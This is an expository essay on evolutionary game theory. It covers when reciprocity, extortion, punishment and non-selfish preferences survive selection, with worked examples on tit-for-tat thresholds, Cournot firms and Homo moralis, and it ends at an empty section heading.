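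The players must not know which round will be the last. If they did, neither would have a reason to cooperate in it, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) describes the usual solution, in which another round follows each one with a fixed probability δ. The game then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds if δ is 0.9. Over ten rounds, the average totals are:

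| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat player earns | 30 | 9 |
| Constant defector earns | 14 | 10 |

The defector gains 5 points in its first round against tit-for-tat but only 1 point in each of the other nine. If tit-for-tat players make up a share *x* of a very large population that pairs off at random, they average 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*), or 9 + 21*x*, while defectors average 10 + 4*x*. Tit-for-tat therefore scores higher and spreads when *x* is greater than 1/17, or about 6% of the population.

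Tit-for-tat declines when its share of the population is below a threshold. This is frequency-dependent selection that favours whichever type is common, so it drives the population towards one type instead of preserving a mixture. Longer relationships lower the threshold, which is 1/(2*n* − 3) for *n* rounds. With 100 rounds, the threshold is only about 0.5% of the population.

### The one-third rule

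A single tit-for-tat player in a population of defectors has nobody to cooperate with, so it earns slightly less than they do. In an infinite population, its line would always die out. In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues showed in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* that in a finite population, chance can make tit-for-tat common enough to earn more than defection, and does so often enough for selection to favour it overall. If selection is weak and the population is not too small, a lone tit-for-tat player is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant whenever tit-for-tat starts to earn more than defection at less than one third of the population.

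The fraction comes from averaging the mutants' advantage over their whole path to takeover. With weak selection, their advantage at each stage counts in proportion to the share of the population that still belongs to the old type, 1 − *x*. Early stages count for more because most lines die out before they reach the later ones. The average value of *x* with these weights is

∫ *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* ÷ ∫ (1 − *x*) d*x* = (1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3

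where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The gap between the two types' payoffs changes in a straight line as *x* rises, so its weighted average equals its value when *x* is one third. At that share in our example, tit-for-tat players average 16 points and defectors 11.3, so selection favours the lone reciprocator.

In a large population the rule requires the game to last more than three rounds on average. Very small populations need longer games, because a reciprocator's help goes to one of its few competitors. With four agents the game must last more than 6.75 rounds, and with three agents more than 10.5.

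*Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* stresses that the rule holds only if selection becomes weak before the population becomes large, and suggests that no similar rule may apply when population size fluctuates. The corresponding condition in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* is that the strength of selection multiplied by population size must approach zero. If the strength of selection is fixed, a large enough population always violates this condition.

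### A large population locks in what is already common

The table shows a lone mutant's chance of taking over divided by that of a neutral mutant, so a value of 1 means selection makes no difference. The values come from applying the exact formula of Nowak and colleagues to the ten-round game, with each point of payoff changing fitness by about 0.1%.

| Population size | Lone tit-for-tat player among defectors | Lone defector among tit-for-tat players |
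|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | effectively zero |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | effectively zero |
| 1,000,000 | roughly 1 in 100 billion | effectively zero |

Selection helps a lone reciprocator most in populations of intermediate size. In a population of a million, the 1/17 threshold is about 59,000 agents, and the reciprocator's descendants would have to reach that number by luck while selection worked against them. Nowak and colleagues prove that for any fixed strength of selection, the reciprocator's chance of taking over falls to zero as the population grows.

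The same arithmetic protects cooperation once it is established. In a population of a million, chance will almost never increase a lone cooperator's descendants to more than 59,000, or reduce an established cooperative majority to fewer than that. Population growth therefore preserves whichever behaviour was established first. Nowak and colleagues also describe a game in which population size determines which of two strategies, A and B, can resist replacement by the other. Only B can with up to 12 agents, both can with 13 to 52, and only A can with 53 or more.

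A large population of defectors can still turn cooperative if reciprocators begin in one place and deal mostly with each other, as they might on a network where each agent has few neighbours. Even a small share of meetings with each other can be enough. If a rare tit-for-tat player meets another with probability *r*, it averages 30*r* + 9(1 − *r*) points, which exceeds the defectors' 10 when *r* is more than 1/21.

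Tit-for-tat is also vulnerable to unconditional cooperators. According to *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, a lone tit-for-tat player in a population of 100 defectors has a 1.3% chance of taking over, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. But after it takes over, unconditional cooperators can easily invade. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they may retaliate against each other for many rounds, while unconditional cooperators keep cooperating after a mistake. Retaliation is thus a disadvantage when there are no defectors left to deter, and the population loses it. Defectors then invade the unconditional cooperators.

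### Extortion and generosity

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed linear relationship between its own score and its partner's. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that strategies that do this need to remember only the previous round. An extortioner uses such a strategy to take the larger share of whatever the pair earns above the 1 point each gets for mutual defection. A generous player accepts the larger share of any shortfall below the 3 points each gets for mutual cooperation.

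Suppose an extortioner's average score per round always exceeds 1 point by three times as much as its partner's does, and a generous player's always falls short of 3 points by twice as much as its partner's does. When the two meet, the only scores that satisfy both conditions are 2.2 points for the extortioner and 1.4 for the generous player. Two extortioners earn 1 point each, and two generous players earn 3 each.

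In a population of two, the extortioner averages 2.2 points to the generous player's 1.4 and will probably take over. In a large population, a single generous player also averages 1.4, but the extortioners mostly meet each other and average about 1. The advantage switches at a population of four with these numbers. With five or more agents, generous players have the higher average in every possible mixture.

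Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) and Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found this pattern across much wider sets of strategies. Extortion did well in very small populations. In larger ones, extortioners could help displace defectors but didn't last, and generous strategies did better. An extortioner beats its partner, which helps only if its partner makes up much of the competition. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* likewise treats populations of two separately, because an earlier study of a large collection of strategies found that they differ from populations of every other size.

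Experiments with people give more mixed results. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) matched people with either an extortionate or a generous partner. Each extortioner outscored its human opponents, but the extortioners earned less than the generous partners because people refused to cooperate fully with them, even though refusing lowered people's own earnings. However, in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and people knew they were playing against a computer. An extortioner does well if its partners learn which choices earn them the most and do not want to punish it.

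The advantage of generosity also depends on agents gaining from their total score. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion persists when players receive a bonus for relative success. This bonus makes each partner a direct rival, as in a population of two, even when there are many other agents.

### Why large groups are harder than pairs

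All these players meet in pairs. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* extends extortion and generosity to groups of *n* players, drawn at random from a population of *N*. Punishment is harder to target in groups larger than two, because a player who stops cooperating to punish one defector also stops helping everyone else.

Suppose 90% of agents cooperate only as long as all their partners do. In pairs, such an agent finds a cooperative partner with probability 0.9. In groups of ten, cooperation lasts only if all nine of its partners are cooperative, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. In groups of a hundred, the probability is 0.9⁹⁹, or about one in 34,000.

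In 1988, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled this problem with groups that form at random and play a repeated game in which everyone shares the benefits of each member's contribution. In a simplified version, each contribution lowers the contributor's payoff by *c* and produces a total benefit *b*, which the *n* members share equally. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and continue only if everyone else contributed in the previous round. The other agents never contribute.

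In the first round, a reciprocator does worse than a defector by *c* − *b*/*n*. If all of its partners are reciprocators, it then gains *b* − *c* in every later round. With *p* as the share of reciprocators and *m* as the average number of rounds, they do better than defectors if

*p*ⁿ⁻¹ × (*b* − *c*)(*m* − 1) > *c* − *b*/*n*

The table gives the share they need when a contribution costs 1, produces 1.5 in total, and the game lasts ten rounds.

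| Group size | Share of reciprocators needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 100 | 98.5% |

Longer relationships help much less than they do in pairs. Even if the game lasts a thousand rounds, groups of 100 need 94% reciprocators.

Reciprocators could be more tolerant, but then defectors can exploit them. If a group of ten tolerates one defector, the defector receives 1.35 units per round and each of the nine contributors receives 0.35. An agent loses something by defecting only in groups that already contain as many defectors as the others will tolerate. Boyd and Richerson concluded that this kind of reciprocity is unlikely to evolve in large groups, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) put the practical limit at about ten members.

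A little assortment could get tit-for-tat started in pairs, but it's less likely to help in larger groups, because a rare reciprocator needs a whole group of its own kind instead of one partner. Boyd et al. (2014) consider it unclear whether the low relatedness in human foraging groups could get conditional cooperation started in larger groups. They also point out that even pairwise reciprocity is very rare among other vertebrates, although many live in groups, so the theory for pairs may leave out something important.

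### Reputation and choice of partner

Reputation allows agents to respond to how a stranger has treated others. Suppose agents help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and let *q* be the chance that an agent knows its partner's record. When nearly everyone follows this rule, helpers average *b* − *c*. A defector still gets help from those who don't recognise it and averages *b*(1 − *q*). Helpers therefore do better if

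*q* > *c*/*b*

In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) finds that indirect reciprocity can sustain cooperation only if *q*, the probability of knowing another agent's reputation, exceeds the cost of helping divided by its benefit to the recipient. Population size does not appear in this condition but may affect *q*. If each agent can keep track of 300 others, meets partners at random, and gives help worth three times its cost, the condition fails once the population exceeds about 900. *More altruistic punishment* makes the same point about human societies, where people in larger populations meet more strangers whose reputations they don't know. Gossip or public records can raise *q* again if they are accurate and defectors can't easily change their identity.

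Agents can also use reputation to choose their partners. *The moral consequences of social selection* describes how people prefer altruists as marriage or foraging partners, so altruists often end up together. This produces the assortment that Hamilton's rule requires. A large population can help by offering more potential partners, but it also gives a cheat more people to approach after the first victims leave. Partner choice works only if agents can judge candidates beforehand and are free to leave. It doesn't help with a benefit like clean air, which nobody can withhold from those who refuse to contribute.

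### Who pays for punishment?

In a large group, punishment has an advantage over withdrawing cooperation because it can target the defector alone. The group needs to know only who defected, and a few defectors don't have to end cooperation for everyone. But punishing takes effort or invites retaliation. Henrich and Boyd argue that punishers provide a public good, so cooperators who don't punish can exploit them. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (2020) describes how these second-order free riders could spread until cooperation collapses.

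The problem of second-order free riders, who cooperate but leave the punishing to others, may be milder than the original free-rider problem. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) note in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* that cooperating puts an agent at a disadvantage however many defectors there are, while punishing does so only when someone defects. When almost everyone cooperates, punishers do nearly as well as second-order free riders, and even weak selection between groups can maintain punishment. This does not explain how punishment becomes common when there are still many defectors to punish.

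Other models reduce the burden on punishers further. In a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, described in Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation*, members first signal that they are willing to punish and act only if enough others signal too, so a lone punisher never has to confront a group of defectors. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) models punishers who can act only some of the time and defectors who can start cooperating after being punished. Under these conditions, modest punishment produced a great deal of cooperation without selection between groups.

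Occasional punishment is different from unreliable punishment, though. In the experiments of *The cost of noise*, players could not be sure that a punishment would take effect as they intended, and punishment failed to sustain cooperation. It may also be harder to see who contributed in a larger group, so a mechanism that works in a model with perfect information could fail in a real group of the same size.

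### Why punishment can preserve a useless custom

In "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups" (1992), Boyd and Richerson considered moralistic strategies, which punish people who break a rule and also people who fail to punish rule-breakers. When nearly everyone follows such a strategy, it is in each member's interest to obey the rule and enforce it. This is true whatever the rule requires, so punishment can stabilise a useless or harmful custom as easily as a helpful one.

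Suppose a village of 100 people holds a yearly ritual that takes 10 units of resources from each of them and benefits nobody. Anyone who skips it loses half a unit to each villager who punishes them. If all 99 others punish, a person who skips saves 10 units but loses 49.5, and so ends up 39.5 units worse off. Everyone therefore performs the ritual, and the village wastes 1,000 units a year.

The custom survives as long as more than 20 of the other villagers would punish a dissenter. Punishers lose little because they rarely need to act. If punishing someone takes 0.1 units and one person a year misses the ritual by accident, each punisher loses only 0.1 units a year. A villager who refused to punish would save that amount but lose 49.5 units if the others punished refusal too.

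A villager who drops the ritual does worse than one who keeps it, so unlike the traits in the original argument, the ritual does not put those who keep it at a disadvantage. All the villagers would be better off if they dropped it together, but competition between individuals will not bring this about because it rewards conformity. The same mechanism could protect something valuable. If Alexander's rats punished any rat that gave up art, a rat that did so to spend more time looking for food would no longer gain by it, at least until rats without the rule arrived from another island.

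In computer simulations too, punishment can make the content of a rule partly arbitrary. In *Normative Feeling* (2024), agents ate from a shared resource, and in one version they could also punish others for how they ate. Behaviour within each population became more uniform in both versions, but separate runs settled on clearly different behaviour only with punishment, which suggests that history determined which habit became the rule. A model in *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* implies that harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm's success in the model depends on how much it disadvantages the individual.

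*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) reports a similar result from an experiment on people, who played a public goods game changed so that contributing made both the contributor and the group poorer. Players would have earned more by keeping their money, but they contributed more when they could punish each other. Many seem to have brought a norm of contributing from situations where it is useful and enforced it in a game where it did harm.

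Some seemingly pointless rules may help a group maintain its important ones. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) discusses rules that have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, such as a dress code. If such rules are easy to follow, they give members frequent chances to see whether the group still enforces its rules, including the important ones that people seldom break. In an earlier simulation, groups with easy-to-follow silly rules maintained their size better after shocks to their members' confidence in enforcement. This benefit can't justify a ritual as burdensome as the village's, and an observer would find it hard to tell rules that help in this way from rituals like that one.

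### How quickly do groups lose harmful customs?

A village that wastes 1,000 units a year may lose members, land or wars to a village that doesn't. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) make such competition between groups central to their account of how people came to cooperate on a large scale. This competition can remove a custom only if some groups have the custom and others don't, and if those differences last despite migration between groups.

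We can use the replicator equation to estimate how fast the ritual would disappear if whole groups are the competing agents. If groups without the ritual multiply 5% faster per generation, the ritual takes about 184 generations to fall from 99% of groups to 1%, or about 4,600 years at 25 years per generation. With a 20% advantage, it still takes about 1,150 years.

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often local groups broke up or died out. Between about 2% and 31% did so in each generation, depending on the region. They calculated from these rates that a custom which benefits the group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through the replacement of some groups by others. Many customs change much faster, so other processes must often be responsible. People may copy a richer neighbouring group, or agree to abandon a custom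 together, which removes the penalty for being the first to abandon it.

If every group has the same harmful custom, competition between groups can't remove it. A single worldwide population with one set of enforced rules could therefore keep a wasteful rule longer than many separate groups would, even though it contained more individuals.

### When people punish the cooperators

The models so far mostly assume that people punish those who break a cooperative rule. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter, 2008) tested this assumption by running the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities around the world. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to a group project returned 0.4 tokens to each member. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if no one contributed, but any player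 could earn more by keeping tokens.

The groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten rounds with it. When punishment was available, players saw what the others had contributed and could then assign them deduction points. Each point took one token from the punisher and three from the target, who did not learn who had assigned it.

Players in every city punished people who had contributed less than they had. In some cities, they also punished people who had contributed as much or more, sometimes just as harshly. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

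| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Students in Boston and Copenhagen did not start out much more generous than those in Muscat, so an experiment without punishment would not have shown most of the difference between them.

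Revenge probably explains part of this behaviour. Across the cities as a whole, players who had been punished in one round used more antisocial punishment in the next, perhaps because they suspected the high contributors of having punished them. Antisocial punishment was also more severe in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. These correlations come from 16 groups of students in countries that differ in many other ways, so they don't establish that a weak rule of law causes people to punish cooperators.

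The groups had only four members, and everyone's contribution was visible. Retaliation could do more damage in larger groups. *Evolution of cooperation, punishment and retaliation*, in the CoMSES Computational Model Library, describes a 2008 model by Janssen and Bushman in which cooperation and costly punishment failed to evolve in larger populations once agents could retaliate. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the danger of retaliation is one reason modern societies discourage private revenge and leave punishment to the state.

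## Can preferences for something other than success survive selection?

In the experiment by Herrmann and colleagues, some students paid tokens to take revenge. Many agents want things besides their own gain, such as revenge, fairness, having the biggest company in the trade, or, for some of Bostrom's uploads, the pleasure of doing their own thinking. Agents that want only success may not end up with the most success, because success often depends on other agents, who may treat an agent differently because of what it wants.

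In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way to study how preferences evolve, now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, agents choose the action that best satisfies their preferences, given what they expect others to do. Their actions produce material payoffs, such as money, food or offspring, and preferences that lead to higher material payoffs become more common. The satisfaction an agent gets from revenge can therefore influence its choices without adding to the material payoff that determines which preferences spread.

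In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Guth (1995) applied the method to agents who return harm even when it is too late to prevent the damage. Suppose an owner has 10 units and a thief can take 4 of them. Revenge would use up 1 more of the owner's units and take 6 from the thief. An owner who cares only about material payoffs won't take revenge, so the thief steals and the owner keeps 6. If the thief can see that the owner enjoys revenge, he expects to lose 2 units overall by stealing, so he doesn't steal and the owner keeps all 10. But the thief still steals if he can't see this, and the vengeful owner is left with 5.

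The owner wants revenge for its own sake in both cases. But when the thief can see this preference, it raises the owner's fitness, so it is an instrumental trait. It lowers the owner's fitness only when it is hidden from the thief.

### Two firms, one with a taste for output

Suppose two firms sell the same product, have no costs, and face a price of 1 minus their total output. A firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns a profit of *x*(1 − *x* − *y*), which is highest when *x* = (1 − *y*)/2. If both firms maximise profit, each produces one third and earns 0.111.

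Selection depends only on profit, but one firm's owner now also values output itself, at 0.25 a unit. He therefore acts as if the price were 0.25 higher than it is and produces (1.25 − *y*)/2.

| | Output, firm with the taste | Output, rival | Profit, firm with the taste | Profit, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taste in either firm | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Rival sees the taste and adapts | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
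| Taste is hidden | 0.458 | 0.333 | 0.0955 | 0.0694 |

A rival that sees an owner's taste for high output expects the owner to produce a lot whatever the rival does, so the rival's best response is to cut its own output. That cut keeps the price from collapsing, and the owner who cares about something besides profit makes more profit than one who doesn't. Owners who want only profit can get the same advantage by hiring a manager and openly rewarding the manager for sales as well as profits, an idea Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd explored in 1987.

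If the taste is hidden, the rival keeps producing one third and the price falls further. The firm with the taste still earns more than its rival, but both earn less than the 0.111 that firms earn in markets where no firm has the taste.

### Spite in small populations

Whether the hidden taste spreads depends on which other firms are in the population. If these two firms are the whole population, the taste spreads, because the firm that has it earns 0.0955 and its rival earns 0.0694. If the population is four firms in two separate markets, the taste declines, because the other three firms earn an average of 0.0972, which is more than 0.0955.

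More generally, a hidden taste worth *t* a unit lowers the firm's own profit by *t*²/4 and its rival's by *t*/6. In a population of *N* firms paired off in separate markets, the harm to one rival reduces the average of the other *N* − 1 firms by only *t*/(6(*N* − 1)). The taste therefore spreads only if

*t* < 2 / (3(*N* − 1))

The limit is 0.67 for two firms, 0.0067 for a hundred, and less than one in a million for a million firms.

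Biologists call behaviour spiteful if it harms the actor and harms others more. The economist Mark Schaffer analysed spite in finite populations in 1988, and a year later his paper *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* applied the idea to firms. Schaffer showed that when firms have market power, meaning that their own decisions affect the price, the firms that survive may not be those that maximise profit. A firm may give up some profit and lower its own chance of survival, yet still outlast profit-maximising rivals if it lowers theirs more. Before this work, economists had often assumed, following Milton Friedman, that surviving firms maximise profit.

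Spite can be much stronger than the table shows. In a population of two, selection stops changing the firms' output only when each produces one half. The price is then zero and both earn nothing, but neither can earn more than the other by changing its output. In earlier sections, disadvantageous traits could survive in a small population by chance, whereas here selection favours spite, much as it favours extortion in a population of two.

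The result for large populations depends on the firms being spread over many markets. If all *N* firms sell in one market, they all get the same price, so a firm that produces more than the rest earns more than they do as long as the price is above zero. A taste for output can then spread in a population of any size, but only until it is worth 1/*N* a unit, or 0.01 with a hundred firms, because that is enough to bring the price to zero.

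### When others can see the preference

A visible taste can be an advantage in other games too. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of departure from payoff-maximising, some degree of the departure benefits the player who has it. So if agents with higher payoffs multiply at the expense of the rest, the population will not converge on pure payoff-maximisers.

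The proof separates the direct effect of a preference, which comes from the change in the agent's own action, from the indirect effect, which comes from the change in everyone else's. When payoffs vary smoothly, an agent that is maximising its payoff loses almost nothing by changing its action slightly, while the response of others can raise its payoff by much more. If the firm's taste for output is 0.01 a unit, it loses 0.000025 when the taste is hidden and gains about 0.0011 when the rival can see it, which is over 40 times the loss.

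The theorem assumes that players see each other's preferences perfectly and can vary their actions continuously. It also doesn't specify which departure will help. In a game where a little altruism helps, a little spite will usually hurt, and vice versa. Large departures can also fail. In the two-firm example, a visible taste raises profit most at 0.25 against a profit-maximiser and lowers it above 0.5.

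A preference that survives in this way may leave everyone worse off. If the rival's owner can also acquire the taste, selection settles when both owners have a taste worth 0.2 per unit. Each firm then produces 0.4 and earns 0.08, compared with 0.111 if both owners cared only about profit. If only one owner gave up the taste, that owner would earn even less, 0.071.

Heifetz and colleagues use a more general version of this game, in which a number *b* measures how far one player's activity reduces the return on the other's. They interpret the taste as overconfidence about the return on one's own activity. With a basic return of 1, selection settles on a taste of

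*b*² / (4 + 2*b* − *b*²)

When *b* is 0.5, the players are rivals. The taste that survives is 0.053, and it lowers each player's payoff from 0.160 to 0.155. When *b* is −0.5, each player's effort helps the other. The taste that survives is 0.091, and it raises each player's payoff from 0.444 to 0.463. When *b* is 0, neither player affects the other, and the taste disappears.

A larger group does not necessarily weaken the effect. With ten firms instead of two, the firm with a visible taste of 0.25 earns 0.0217, compared with 0.0083 if all ten maximised profit, because its nine rivals produce less. But all nine have to notice the taste and respond to it.

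Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya supplied a different argument in 2007 for games with only a few actions, where one is needed. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, a population of defectors earns 1 point per meeting. Suppose a new type likes to cooperate with its own kind and defect against everyone else. If players can see each other's preferences, two of the new type earn 3 points each when they meet. Against defectors they earn 1 point, the same as the defectors do, so the new type spreads. A new type can invade in this way whenever a symmetric outcome gives players less than they could earn by all acting alike.

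### Art, mimics and choice of partner

This theory offers less hope for the survival of a taste for music, games or art than it may seem to. Suppose a firm makes a profit of 0.111, and its owner spends 0.01 of that on paintings that only he sees. The rival's best output is still one third, whether or not it knows about the paintings. The spending therefore has no indirect effect on the firm's profit, and the firm is left with 0.101 and loses ground to firms that reinvest all 0.111.

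Output can be slightly above or below its most profitable level with little loss, but the same isn't true of spending on useless paintings. The most profitable amount to spend on them is zero, and nobody can spend less than that, so every unit spent is a full loss. Heifetz and colleagues note that their proof does not cover choices at such a limit. An interest in art too weak to affect spending would be neutral, and one strong enough to affect it would reduce profit unless it changed how somebody else behaved. Visibility therefore protects a taste for output, revenge or cooperation because these tastes change what others do.

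Even those tastes are vulnerable to imitation. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) credits the economist Larry Samuelson with the objection that mimics could signal a preference for cooperation and then defect. In the example above, a rare mimic among conditional cooperators earns 5 points per meeting, while they earn 3 from each other. Mimicry stops being an advantage only if keeping up the pretence uses more than 2 points, or if the cooperators learn to detect it and keep up as disguises improve. The paper therefore lets the ability to read preferences and the ability to disguise them evolve together with the preferences.

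Agents that can see one another's preferences may also use them to choose partners, which doesn't necessarily favour the nicest. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) compares selfish agents with "efficient" ones, who want the highest joint payoff for the pair. Either type can fail to prevail. Selfish agents are hard to exploit but may be unable to sustain the most productive arrangement. Efficient agents can sustain it, but they don't mind how the payoff is divided, so a partner can take most of it. If a pair produces 10 units and the efficient member accepts 2, it gets less than a selfish agent whose pair produces only 6 and splits them equally.

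### When nobody can see the preference

If preferences are completely hidden and agents meet at random in a large population, no indirect effect makes up for the direct loss. Ely and Yilankaya, in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences* (2001), concluded that behaviour in the population as a whole must then be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, meaning that no agent could raise its own fitness by acting differently while the others did not change. Two firms that each produce one third satisfy this condition, but a firm that produces 0.458 does not.

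Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, studied a population that divides into subgroups to interact. They found that when agents cannot see each other's preferences, those that care only about their own material payoff resist invasion by small numbers of agents with other preferences in essentially any standard setting. In many settings, such agents also take over from any starting point. Both results require a large number of subgroups. This fits the two-firm example, where the taste spreads in a single pair but declines once there is a second pair to compare it with.

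These results restrict what agents do more than what they want. A shopkeeper who is honest because he loves honesty is at no disadvantage in a trade where honesty is also the most profitable policy. He would lose out only when his preference led him to act differently from a profit-maximiser. Such hidden preferences can last indefinitely, but they are exposed to selection whenever conditions change.

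Preferences are also hard to hide from someone who keeps meeting the same agent. In the two-firm example, the rival can respond to the other firm's output without knowing about the owner's taste. If it sees an output of 0.458, its best reply next time is 0.271. The firm with the taste then raises its output to 0.490, the rival cuts back again, and the two approach the outputs they would have reached if the taste had been visible from the start. Hidden preferences are mostly a problem among strangers, and agents in a large population meet strangers more often if their contacts are random.

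Between full visibility and none, much depends on how the information arrives. Suppose rivals discover the firm's taste in a share *q* of its markets and suspect nothing in the rest, and that the firm knows which markets are which. The visible markets bring a gain of (*t* − 2*t*²)/9 and the hidden ones a loss of *t*²/4, so the taste pays if

*t* < 4*q* / (9 − *q*)

In this game, a preference of strength 0.25 is advantageous only if rivals see it in at least 53% of markets. If they see it in 1% of markets, the preference can be no stronger than about 0.004 to be advantageous, so a little visibility protects only a weak preference.

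In the prisoner's dilemma, rare but perfect recognition can be enough for cooperation to survive. If conditional cooperators recognise each other in one meeting in a hundred and defect in the rest, they average 1.02 points with each other and lose nothing to defectors. This is an example of a result by Dekel and colleagues. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that the result does not extend to frequent but almost uninformative signals. Suppose 51% of conditional cooperators blush and so do 50% of defectors. While the cooperators are rare, nearly everyone who blushes is a defector, so a cooperator who trusts a blush will usually earn nothing.

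### Homo moralis

Hidden preferences can also survive through assortment, where agents with similar preferences are more likely to meet. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) notes in its literature review that evolution may then favour a partly moral type, *Homo moralis*. The name comes from *Homo Moralis* (2013), in which Alger and Weibull asked which hidden preferences selection would favour in a large population with any given degree of assortment.

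Let π(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff to an agent that does *x* when its partner does *y*. *Homo moralis* maximises

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*)

The first term is the agent's own payoff given what its partner actually does. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner did the same, which Alger and Weibull connect to Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everyone to follow. The weight κ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the degree of morality. At 0 the agent is purely selfish, and at 1 it does what would be best if everyone did it, whatever its partner does.

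Their main result is that selection favours κ = σ, where σ is the index of assortment, the *r* of Hamilton's rule measured while mutants are rare.

To see why, take a rare mutant that does *x* among residents that do *y*. It meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident otherwise, so it earns

(1 − σ) π(*x*, *y*) + σ π(*x*, *x*)

on average. This is exactly what *Homo moralis* maximises when κ is σ. A population of such agents already does whatever would bring a rare mutant the highest payoff, so no mutant can do better than the residents. In the donation game, *Homo moralis* gives when κ*b* > *c*, which becomes Hamilton's rule once κ equals the degree of assortment.

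In the two-firm game, two such firms each produce 1/(3 + κ). The same formula covers spite, where κ is negative. Alger and Weibull note that assortment can be negative in a finite population with few mutants. Setting κ to −1/(*N* − 1), the assortment under random pairing, gives the output on which selection settles, although their definition of *Homo moralis* excludes negative weights.

| Population | Assortment | Output per firm | Profit per firm |
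|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | −1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Four firms, random pairs | −0.33 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| 100 firms, random pairs | −0.01 | 0.334 | 0.111 |
| Very large, random pairs | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| Very large, assorted like siblings | 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.122 |
| Very large, always with own type | 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

Growth alone turns spiteful firms into selfish ones. They become considerate only if they meet their own type more often than they would by chance, and even then they are considerate only of each other. The most "moral" firms in the table restrict output as a cartel would, at their customers' expense.

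*Homo moralis* differs from an altruist, who cares about the partner's payoff. Suppose two people earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Everyone currently chooses B. An altruist also chooses B, because switching would hurt both people. *Homo moralis* with a κ above one half chooses A, since 2κ is then greater than 1, so both people get nothing. A rare agent that chooses A can do well on average only if it meets its own type more than half the time.

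The stability result is less general than it first appeared. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample and a way to repair the result. The result also fails if agents can randomise between actions, or if partners can settle on different roles. When agents can randomise, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. Assortment still favours some concern beyond one's own payoff, but whether that concern is for a principle or for the partner depends on details of the model.

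An experiment could separate the two motives by giving people choices on which *Homo moralis* and an altruist would disagree, as they do about A and B, and estimating how much weight each person gives to the moral term and to the partner's payoff. But this would measure only people's current preferences. They could have learned to ask "what if everyone did that?" from parents and teachers, so finding the preference in a laboratory wouldn't show that assortment produced it or that it would survive stronger competition.

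## Do competitive markets drive out what does not pay?

Firms and investors compete for decades, far longer than the hour or two of a laboratory game. Economists have long argued that this competition works much like natural selection. Firms that lose money close, and investors who choose badly have less to invest next time. According to the market selection hypothesis, those that survive long competition therefore behave as if they sought only profit, whatever their actual goals are. If so, a taste for anything unprofitable should last only where competition is weak.

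### Success without trying

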